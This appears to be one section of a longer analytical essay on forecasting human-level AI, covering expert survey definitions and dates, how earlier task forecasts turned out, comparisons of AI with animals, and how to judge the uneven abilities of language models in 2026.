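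AI Impacts used the same term, usually shortened to HLMI, in a series of surveys that began in 2016, but defined it much more strictly.

### What respondents are asked to imagine

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the wording that respondents read. HLMI is achieved when:

- "unaided machines", so a program whose work a doctor still has to check does not qualify,
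- "can accomplish every task", which includes plumbing and surgery, and does not let strength at one task make up for weakness at another,
- "better and more cheaply than human workers", so a machine that only equals people fails, and so does one that beats them at ten times the price.

Respondents are told to ignore aspects of a task "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury. They are also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could arrive while most people still had their jobs, and to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The wording doesn't specify whether "human workers" means average workers or the best ones.

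The same surveys ask other respondents about *full automation of labour*. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and labour is fully automated when every occupation is fully automatable. The instructions about juries and feasibility are the same, so the main difference is that this question is about occupations rather than tasks.

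The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people predict events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This sets a clearer human standard than HLMI does, but leaves out mainly physical occupations such as plumbing. The forecasters predict whether and when most members of the institute's expert panel will agree that AGI exists, which is slightly different from predicting AGI itself.

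Such results are easy to misreport. In an earlier round, the average expert thought that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first published this as the probability of the rapid scenario and later corrected it. The two can be very different. If every expert were sure that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, they would also be sure that most of the panel would not.

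Metaculus lists tests that a single system has to pass, so its questions need neither a panel nor the word "every". Its "weakly general" AI must pass a fairly easy Turing test, identify what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences, beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics part of an American university entrance exam, and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Its "general" AI must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car, and do very well on exam questions and programming problems. Success on these tests is much easier to check than HLMI, but a system could pass them all and still be unable to do many jobs.

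### The slowest skill decides the date

HLMI requires a machine to match people at every task. Because skills develop at different rates, the first machine to reach it would already be far better than people at many tasks. Grace made this argument in 2015, noting that an AI built to match people then would have been far better than them at arithmetic from the start.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose a machine has five skills, all at 1% of human level, that double every 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years respectively. A skill that doubles every *T* years reaches human level after *T* × log₂(100), or about 6.6*T*, years. The slowest skill gets there after about 33 years, when a skill with doubling time *T* is at 100^(5/*T* − 1) times human level.

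| Doubling time | Reaches human level after | Level when the slowest skill reaches human level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 100 million times human |
| 2 years | 13 years | 1,000 times |
| 3 years | 20 years | 22 times |
| 4 years | 27 years | 3 times |
| 5 years | 33 years | Equal |

For more than 26 years, this machine would outperform people on at least one task without being human-level. Real machines have been in roughly this position since ENIAC.

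The toy case assumes the skills develop independently. Language models are a partial counterexample, because developers train one general system and many of its abilities improve together. If all five skills had doubling times between 4.5 and 5 years, none would be more than 1.7 times human level when the slowest reached it. Developers can also move their effort to whatever is holding a system back. If they made the fifth skill double every year once the fourth reached human level, the fifth would reach human level after about 28 years instead of 33. At that point, the fastest skill would still be at 2.5 million times human level, but the fourth would be at only 1.3 times.

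The units are a bigger problem. "A thousand times human" makes sense for calculation speed, but Elo ratings have no natural zero, so no chess player can be twice as good as another. Some skills also have a ceiling. If a typist copies 95% of words correctly, a perfect machine is only 1.05 times as accurate. A machine that copies 99.95% correctly is also about 1.05 times as accurate as the typist, but it makes a hundredth as many mistakes.

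The part of Grace's argument about order holds whatever units are used. If skills reach human level at different times, a machine that has just matched people at the last skill is already better than them at the rest. How much better depends on how unevenly the skills develop and on how people measure them. For forecasters, this means that the effects people predict from human-level AI may begin before any system technically qualifies, as AI Impacts also warns.

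Survey respondents also seem to expect that the last skill to reach human level will improve slowly. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance after thirty years. In the toy case, the slowest skill would be 1.3 times human level after two years and 64 times after thirty.

### The dates people gave

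*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, which asked when machines would collectively be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) introduces AI Impacts' newest survey. That survey dates from December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

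| Fieldwork | Survey | People | Even chance of human-level AI, as defined | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | 2040 (most professions) | Not asked |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Late 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | 524 | 2060 (almost all tasks) | Not asked |
| June–August 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
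| October 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Each person in the AI Impacts surveys gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. This date is not the same as the middle respondent's answer. The researchers could not average the years directly because a few people gave enormous numbers. In the 2023 survey, those answers raised the mean number of years until a 90% chance of full automation to about a million.

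The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in the next survey the forecast date was 13 years earlier. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024.

About 90% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. It wrote to researchers who had published at six leading venues, and Portfolio reports that this probably left out many people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. If those people expect faster progress, as the heads of their companies generally do, a fuller sample would have given an earlier date. The answers also predate every AI system released in 2025 and 2026. In the surveys up to 2023, people who were undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who were undergraduates in North America, although both groups could read the same research.

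More recent forecasts use other definitions. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming the panel does agree, the experts' median year was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, was 2047. The experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and an even chance only later. The same experts gave AI an even chance of being able, by 2030, to complete with 80% success software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more.

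Forecasters on Metaculus give much earlier dates. In July 2026, the site listed August 2028 for weakly general AI, based on about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for general AI, based on about 1,900. Grace and colleagues report that Metaculus's date for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

The newest survey, by the news site Cybernews, questioned 103 researchers in the first days of October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The middle respondent therefore expected it between about 2029 and 2031. However, 52.4% thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough.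 The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but some researchers clearly think that machines have already reached human level by at least one definition.

Definitions do not explain all the differences between these dates, because a harder target can have an earlier date. HLMI includes all physical work and has to be cheaper than people, yet its date of 2042 is earlier than the one for an AGI that only has to do non-physical jobs. The surveys asked different groups at different times, so this comparison alone does not show that wording matters. The gap within AI Impacts' own surveys is better evidence that it does.

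### Every task by 2042, every job by 2098

Jobs consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they should be able to do every job too. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than HLMI. But respondents to the 2016 survey put it 75 years later, and the gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should hold similar views. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the gap exists.

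Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. Respondents asked about full automation may have allowed for wars and bans, which could explain why they gave it lower chances. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and the percentages there can be used to test this explanation. Respondents gave HLMI just over a 50% chance of arriving by about 2050, and full automation a 20% chance. If disruption explained the whole difference, it would have to prevent automation in about 60% of cases. By 2110 the chances were 80% and 50%, so disruption would have to prevent it in only about 38% of cases. The chance that a disruption has already happened cannot fall over time, so disruption cannot be the whole explanation.

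Some respondents may have estimated when employers would replace all workers, although the question told them to consider feasibility, not deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND, makes this mistake when it describes full automation of labour as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment".

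People may also think that a job is more than its tasks. A surgeon cuts, stitches and reads scans, but she also has to decide during an operation whether to stop. That decision is also a task, so HLMI would include it. But a respondent who reads "every task" may picture only tasks that could be put in a benchmark, and think of the others only when the question mentions surgeons.

Before survey respondents give a date for full automation, they estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last, so they have the hardest cases in mind when they give the date. People who answer the HLMI question get no such prompt and may think of a typical task instead. In the toy case, the middle skill reaches human level after 20 years and the last after 33, so thinking of different tasks could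 by itself produce a gap, though perhaps not one of 56 years. AI Impacts could test this by leaving out the occupation questions for half of the respondents.

A smaller change in wording also has a large effect. Half of the respondents say in how many years an event will have a given probability, and the other half say how probable it is within a given number of years. In 2023, the median respondent in the first group expected an even chance of HLMI in 20 years. The median respondent in the second group gave a 30% chance within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. The averaged probability curves for the two versions reach 50% at 17 and 34 years, or roughly 2040 and 2057. AI Impacts published a date of 2047, which lies between them because it combines both halves of the sample. The 17-year difference between the versions is larger than the much-discussed 13-year fall in the published date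 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Most respondents therefore seem to work out a date only when they see the question, based on what it makes them think of. Adamczewski mentions that purists might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". He treats the two questions as versions of one and combines the answers with equal weight. For 2023 this gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement, and a fair objection is that the middle of two inconsistent answers need not be closer to the truth than either.

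He does have a good reason for wanting a single figure. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither. Readers of those six would have learned that experts expect machines to outperform people by 2047, but not that other experts in the same survey had said 2116.

Changes between surveys are probably more informative than any single date, because the wording stays nearly the same and its effects should partly cancel out. The two dates moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022, but both have moved earlier in each survey since then, so researchers do seem to expect faster progress than they did.

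### How the forecasts for single tasks turned out

Nobody can check the 2042 forecast yet, but the surveys also cover many narrower tasks, and the forecast dates for some of those have passed. The table compares dates from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, with what happened.

| Task | Even chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of the video game *Angry Birds* better than the best people | 2019 | Late |
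| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | About on time, judging by Pluribus in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop employee | 2022 | Late; robots can fold clothes, but slowly |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players while seeing only the screen | 2022 | Close; AlphaStar beat a leading professional in 2018, but not the very best |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | On time or slightly early |
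| Write simple Python programs from a description | 2024 | About three years early |
| Write a history essay that would earn a high mark at school | 2026 | About three years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | About 25 years early |

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam problems. The best human entrant had scored 90. The problems were already public, so the comparison is imperfect, but even a generous allowance for this would not bring the achievement close to the forecast date of 2050. Respondents in 2016 did not expect machines to prove publishable theorems until around 2060, and the FrontierMath scores of 2026 suggest that this date was also much too late.

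Overall, the forecasters were too cautious about writing, programming and mathematics, and too optimistic about handling objects. They expected machines to assemble LEGO from instructions by about 2024, but that has also taken longer. The 2019 respondents were even more optimistic about LEGO than those of 2016.

The *Angry Birds* forecast is harder to interpret. A task counts as "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Few laboratories care about *Angry Birds*, so the forecast might have been right without anyone noticing. The same definition would make it hard to settle whether HLMI had arrived.

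A 2026 count of early and late forecasts is also lopsided, because a forecast for 2050 can already be proven too late, as with the Putnam, but can't be proven too early until 2050. Forecasts with deadlines around 2020 can be checked for both errors, and some were too early while others were too late. The large error on the Putnam therefore does not show that all long-range forecasts in these surveys are decades too late.

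The average error on single tasks is a poor correction for the HLMI date because HLMI requires every task. If machines still couldn't fold laundry, mastering mathematics 25 years ahead of schedule would not by itself bring HLMI closer. The late forecasts therefore matter more here than the early ones. Success at programming and mathematics could still bring HLMI forward if it helped engineers build better robots, but that is a separate claim about how AI speeds up research.

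The respondents do not seem to base their HLMI dates on their dates for individual tasks. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the surveys and found that the expected dates for 15 of them were later in 2023 than in 2016. Part of this shift is unavoidable, because people who think that a task expected by 2019 is still undone in 2023 have to give a later date. But the expected date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier over the same seven years, even though HLMI cannot arrive before machines can do each of those 15 tasks.

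## 2017 to 2026: AI systems compared with animals by what they can do

Many of the tasks that machines have been slow to master involve moving and handling objects, and animals are good at much of this. Some well-known researchers say that talk of human-level AI is premature because AI has not yet reached the level of a cat.

That argument combines the claim that AI lacks abilities that animals have with the claim that AI must acquire those abilities before it can match people. People often treat evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second. For example, Hackaday's *Why LLMs Are Less Intelligent Than Crows* describes crows adjusting public taps to get a trickle for drinking or a strong flow for bathing. It then requires an intelligent machine to reason and remember better than a raven, and concludes that language models can never become intelligent. Its evidence about the models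 is also poor, since it claims that they fail even at adding two numbers, though it appeared five months after two language models had reached the gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad.

The claim that AI must acquire animal abilities can also be true by definition. People can find their way round a fence, so a machine that matches people at every task must be able to do it too. But such a machine could learn law before it learned to get round a fence. The claim matters to forecasters only if other abilities depend on animal abilities, because then a machine that can't do what a cat does must also be a long way from matching a lawyer.

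### Animal tests for computer programs

Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* that AI struggles with simple problems that many animals can solve, and that these problems are a "natural stepping stone" to human-like intelligence. In 2019 they tested the first claim by holding the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs took tests adapted from research on animals.

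Each program controlled a ball in a simulated square arena 40 times as wide as the ball. It saw the arena from the ball's position and could turn the ball or move it forwards or backwards. Green and yellow spheres stood for food and earned points, while touching a red one ended the test in failure. The program also lost points as time passed.

Sixty teams spent four months training programs. They could practise with all the walls, ramps and boxes, but they did not see the 300 tests, each with three slightly different versions. Secrecy mattered because a program that practises a test thousands of times may learn a series of moves that works only on that test. For the same reason, researchers who study animals often count only an animal's first attempt.

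In a detour test, food lies behind a barrier, which may be transparent, and the program has to move away from the food to reach it. Other tests check for object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight. In one, the program watches food drop behind a wall and then has to look for it there. Chicks a few days old can keep track of hidden objects. According to *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023), researchers have given hidden-food tests to human infants, several primates and four species of parrot.

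The organisers' website, Animal-AI Olympics, gives these results:

| Test | What the program has to do | Best entry | Average of the top ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food ahead | Move to food directly in front of it | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Y-maze | Choose the better of two rewards, usually both visible | 61 of 69 | 76% |
| Delayed gratification | Wait for a larger reward | 16 of 30 | 34% |
| Spatial elimination | Work out where food must be from where it is not | 7 of 27 | 17% |
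| Detour | Go round a barrier | 12 of 36 | 12% |
| Object permanence | Find food that has moved out of sight | 23 of 90 | 9% |
| Tool use | Push objects to get at food | 10 of 90 | 2% |

For comparison, Crosby and colleagues wrote a very simple program that steered towards whichever side of its view had more food-coloured pixels. It failed every detour and object-permanence test. But it passed 41% of the counting tests, in which a program has to choose the side with more food. The trained programs that beat it overall did no better on the counting tests, on average. More food usually fills more of the picture, so a program can pass some of these tests without counting.

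### Programs against children

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 of the programs with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of the tests, which the children played as an online game. On average the children earned 61% of the available points and the programs 34%. At least six children passed each test. The two best programs earned about 49%, which put them at the 22nd percentile of the children.

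The programs did about as well as the children at finding food in the open and making simple choices, but much worse at getting around obstacles. When food lay behind a transparent barrier, the two best programs kept driving into it. The competition's winner could get food from inside a Y-shaped fence, but failed when it started inside the fence and the food was outside. That failure is better evidence of a missing ability than a low average score, because both fence tests required the same eyesight and steering.

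The children and the programs were not tested under quite the same conditions. The children had twice as long for each test and could learn from one test to the next, while the programs received exact figures for their own speed. The children's scores also depended more on their experience with video games than on their age.

A later version of *The Animal-AI Environment* describes a test of Dreamer-v3, a newer method that learns to predict what will happen around it and had done very well at the video game Minecraft. It practised on one version of every test, which the 2019 teams could not do, but would still have come only 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition. A standard method called PPO would have come 61st, one place below a program that moved at random. The 2019 winner also used a form of PPO, but it had practised for 70 million steps instead of 25 million, in arenas that its designer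 had built by hand, so the training seems to have mattered at least as much as the method.

### Language models in the arena

Language models were trained on a lot of text about walls, ramps and hidden objects, so they might be expected to do better. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the children's 40 tests to three leading models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model took every test three times. It received a picture of the arena and replied with a short script, such as a command to turn 90 degrees and go forward ten units. It could also write a description of the scene and a plan. The script then moved the ball, and the model received a new picture.

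The models passed some tests in the two easiest of the ten levels, and only a few in the harder ones. They never outperformed the ten best programs of 2019, and the children did clearly better than the models. Including a worked example in the instructions made no consistent difference. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with models from 2025 or 2026, so the result may be weak evidence about current ones.

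It is also unclear how much the models' failures came from misunderstanding objects and how much from clumsy controls. Researchers who compare animal species often face this problem. In early experiments, gibbons failed to pull in food using strings that lay on the ground, which made them seem less clever than other apes. In 1967 the psychologist Benjamin Beck raised the strings to shoulder height, and the gibbons solved the problem. Their long, hooked hands, which suit swinging from branches, make it hard to pick up a string from a flat surface.

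The children, aged 6 to 10, also mostly did badly at the arena's virtual version of string-pulling, though human infants can pull in a reward with a string at about 42 weeks and gorilla infants at about 26. This doesn't mean the children understood string less well than infant gorillas do. The game had no "pull" action, so players had to push a large hook or reverse into it, often without being able to see the whole scene.

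The language models had a worse handicap, because a model saw nothing until its script had finished, while a child could correct course at every moment. A model that turned right round could miss food it had passed halfway through the turn. Models often lined up almost correctly with the food and then went just past it. To save money, Mecattaf and colleagues also allowed at most 30 scripts per test, which made tests with many pieces of food especially hard. Researchers could separate understanding from steering by having children play by writing scripts and looking at one picture after each. If the children also failed, the models' low scores would be weak evidence that the models misunderstand objects.

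Later models can use ordinary controls, at least on a screen. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on psychology experiments in a web browser, with the same pictures and buttons that human participants use. It found that a model could finish an experiment without showing the patterns of behaviour that people show in it. So a model might pass every Animal-AI test in a very different way from a child or a crow.

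Models also have trouble with physics when they do not have to steer anything, so clumsy controls are probably not the whole explanation. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, trained models that can interpret pictures on simple physics problems, including some about towers of blocks. The models got better at the kind of problem they had practised. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, then tested whether it helps models to move things in a simulated world and see what happens, as animals do in the real one. The models again improved at the task they had practised, but not reliably at tasks that looked similar and followed the same physical principles.

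### LeCun's cat

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has repeatedly compared AI unfavourably with animals. In 2017, when he led Facebook's AI research, he said that machines were not even close to a rat in general intelligence. In May 2024 he wrote that people needed at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before they worried urgently about controlling systems much smarter than humans.

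LeCun's reason is that a cat understands the physical world, remembers what has happened to it and can plan. A cat that wants to get on top of a wardrobe may judge two jumps before making either, one onto a chair and one from the chair to the wardrobe. A language model writes one word fragment after another, and LeCun doubts that it has any comparable way to predict the results of an action before taking it.

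He also argues that text contains too little information to learn this from. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has about a million nerve fibres from each eye, each carrying about ten bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 10^15 bytes

He estimated that the largest language models of the time had trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, so the child had received about 50 times as much data. But children who are born blind receive only a small fraction of that data and still learn to plan, reason and find their way around, so most of it cannot be necessary for learning these skills.

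LeCun wants to build AI around a *world model*, a system that predicts the results of possible actions so that a machine can choose between them. In June 2025 his colleagues at Meta released one called V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Robot arms using it in unfamiliar laboratories picked up and moved new objects in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts. This is well short of what a cat can do, but the small amount of robot data suggests that the model learned something useful about objects from the video. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops world models.

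### Sutton's squirrel and Karpathy's ghosts

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), said in a September 2025 interview that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He regards language as a thin layer on top.

A squirrel learns throughout its life by acting and seeing what happens. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton objects that a language model's weights never change once people are using it. He thinks such models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He believes learning has to continue because the world is far more complicated than any mind, so every mind must rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

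His business partner, Khurram Javed, gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Engineers would have to work out what data to give it, unless it could learn from its own flights. The interviewer objected that several self-driving car companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation and found this very effective. Javed replied that engineers had to correct the simulation whenever it differed from real roads, and that he wants the machine to do this itself.

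Sutton's view has the same kind of evolutionary support as Brooks's. The last common ancestor of squirrels and people lived only 80 or 90 million years ago, about 98% of the way through the history of life. But, as with Moravec's paradox, evolutionary time is an unreliable guide to what engineers will find difficult. And if squirrel intelligence is nearly all the way to human intelligence, it is a little surprising that so few mammals have gone further.

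Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had earlier supplied the human score for ImageNet, replied to Sutton in October 2025. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes him as saying that AI developers are not building animals. Brains came from evolution, whereas developers train language models to imitate what people have put on the internet. Karpathy calls the results "ghosts or spirits", a different kind of intelligence with a different starting point. He also doubts that animals learn as much from experience as Sutton supposes. A zebra can run within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built in most of that skill.

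If Karpathy is right, the order in which evolution produced abilities does not predict the order in which AI will acquire them. A system that imitates text should do best at whatever people have written about most. This fits his experience with coding agents in 2025. They were good at routine code but kept misinterpreting his unusual project because they defaulted to the usual way of doing things.

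Karpathy nevertheless agrees with much of the criticism. He said that AI agents could not yet do an employee's job, partly because they could not remember what they were told, and that fixing such problems would take about a decade. He also wants developers to make language models more like animals over time. He and Sutton both think that AI needs to learn continually, but they disagree about whether to add this ability to a language model or start again with a system that learns like an animal.

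### Did the animal abilities have to come first?

Results since 2023 count heavily against the strongest version of the claim that AI must match animals before it can do advanced human intellectual tasks. GPT-4 passed an American bar examination in 2023, and language models reached the Olympiad gold-medal score in 2025, although machines had not yet matched the abilities of a cat. These models had no bodies, and their weights did not change in response to what they encountered after training.

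In January 2022, LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it. Everyone knows this, he said, but no text explains it. Language models were answering questions about this correctly within about a year, so he was wrong about what a model could learn from text. He could fairly reply that describing how an object moves is much easier than using that knowledge to act, and the Animal-AI results of 2024 suggest that there was a gap between the two.

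Some robot developers now reverse the order of evolution by starting with language and adding physical skills later. For its kitchen-tidying robots of 2025, Physical Intelligence took a model that had already learned from text and pictures and trained it further on recordings of robots. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, says it is still a fundamental challenge to connect a language model's abstract knowledge with what a particular robot can do in a particular place. *ME-Brain-1.0* (2026) notes that the leading general-purpose agents train mainly on text, code and web pages and do not systematically model physical space. Learning from language has helped robots, but they still need training in moving and handling things.

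Animals and language models therefore seem to have different parts of what people have. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) suggest that the greatest human achievements require language, invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness. They think that many animals have all of these to some degree except complex language, and that chatbots lack only a body and, apparently, awareness. Even if the list is right, it does not imply that animals or chatbots must first match the other's abilities to reach human intelligence.

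A weaker version of the claim about order could still be true. Animal abilities may be unnecessary for exams but essential for some work that looks purely intellectual, such as running a laboratory for a year, where a person has to learn from small surprises and change the plan. This would explain why a system can outperform most lawyers on tests of legal knowledge and still be a poor replacement for a lawyer.

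LeCun's view would gain support if systems built around world models overtook language models at planning in unfamiliar situations, including ones without physical objects. It would lose support if a system trained mostly on text learned to control a robot in an unfamiliar house after little practice.

The best evidence for Sutton's view would be a machine that learned as a squirrel does, without human text, and then acquired language with little further work. If such a machine stayed at a squirrel's level for twenty years, he would be wrong about how much of the distance to human-level intelligence was left. Models with fixed weights would also count against his view if they could learn new jobs over several months as well as people do, helped only by written notes.

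If Karpathy is right, AI will keep improving fastest at tasks with many human examples to imitate, whether or not animals can do them. It would also support his view if robots became as capable as cats once they had enough recordings to learn from. It would count against his view if language models stopped improving at office work for a long period, however much developers added to them, and improved again only after developers rebuilt them to learn as animals do.

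## 2022 to 2026: whether language models have reached human level

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, arguments about human-level AI have mostly been about language models. The same model can draft a contract and debug a program, so it avoids the old objection that a chess program can only play chess. But the leading models of 2026 are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. People often call models with this *uneven profile* "jagged". Whether such a model has reached human level depends on how people combine its strengths and weaknesses into one verdict.

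### The profile in 2026

Models have surpassed people at persuasion. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The human comparison is unusually strong because canvassers persuade strangers for a living, so the result can't be attributed to unmotivated crowdworkers. It is weaker evidence about persuasion that depends on trust built up over months.

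Machines' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero within six months. ARC Prize released the test in March 2026 as a successor to its grid puzzles. It consists of small games without instructions, so players must experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. The scoring rule announced at launch squares the ratio of human moves to machine moves, so a system that takes ten times as many moves as people gets only 1% for a level. This partly explains why the best score at launch was about 0.5%. Human testers solved every game, though no single tester necessarily solved them all.

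Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. On 3 September ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls how much earlier play it can still see. ARC Prize got the lower score with a standard harness that treats every company's models alike, and the higher one with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing a long record of play. The lower score is better for comparing models, though someone who wants to know what the best available system can do might reasonably prefer the higher one. People rely on their own memory and need no harness, so their results are no guide to which score is fairer.

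Open-ended research seems to be harder for models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two projects are a very small sample, and reviewers at leading conferences also reject most papers written by people. The rejections would be stronger evidence if the judges had also graded some human attempts without knowing which were human and which were AI.

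People disagree about whether language models have reached human level on long computer tasks. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Human interns also need help, so a fair comparison requires a similar figure for them.

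### Levels based on the percentage of people outperformed

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, the 2023 grid that rates skill and breadth separately, offers one way to judge whether language models have reached human level. Its lowest level of AI, "Emerging", is roughly that of an unskilled person. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. On this scale, AlphaGo was a Virtuoso in a narrow field, and the general systems of about 2024 were only Emerging.

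The words "skilled adults" raise the standard a great deal. A system rated Competent at translation has to match the median person who can translate, and most people can't. The grid is lenient in other respects. According to *Defining AI Agents*, it counts only what a system achieves, not how, and treats physical abilities as a bonus. But it includes learning new skills among a general system's tasks.

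"Most tasks" is harder to apply. A model could be at the 99th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and at the 20th on the other 40. It would be a Virtuoso if "most" means more than half, but it would not even reach Competent if "most" means nine-tenths. Fletcher and Khan also point out that the grid doesn't specify which tasks count, so two people could agree about what "most" means and still place the same model at different levels.

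*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter rule. It sorts tests into families, such as reasoning and memory, and a system reaches a level only if its worst result in every family passes a threshold. This rule doesn't rely on the word "most", but its result depends on how finely the tests are divided into families. A system with an independent 95% chance of passing each family would pass all of them 77% of the time if there were five families, but only 8% of the time if there were fifty.

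### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper led by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. For over a century, psychologists have given people many mental tests and looked at which results go together. The theory organises their findings into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for machines and gave each 10 points. A score of 100% means a machine matches a well-educated adult in all ten.

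| Ability | One of the things it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out a hidden rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
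| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making any up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong with a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Writing down what someone says | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Psychologists drew up this list before anyone wanted to use it on language models, so, as Aguilera Briones observes, a company cannot pass by quietly choosing the abilities its model has. But the choices about how to adapt the tests and set the weights were new.

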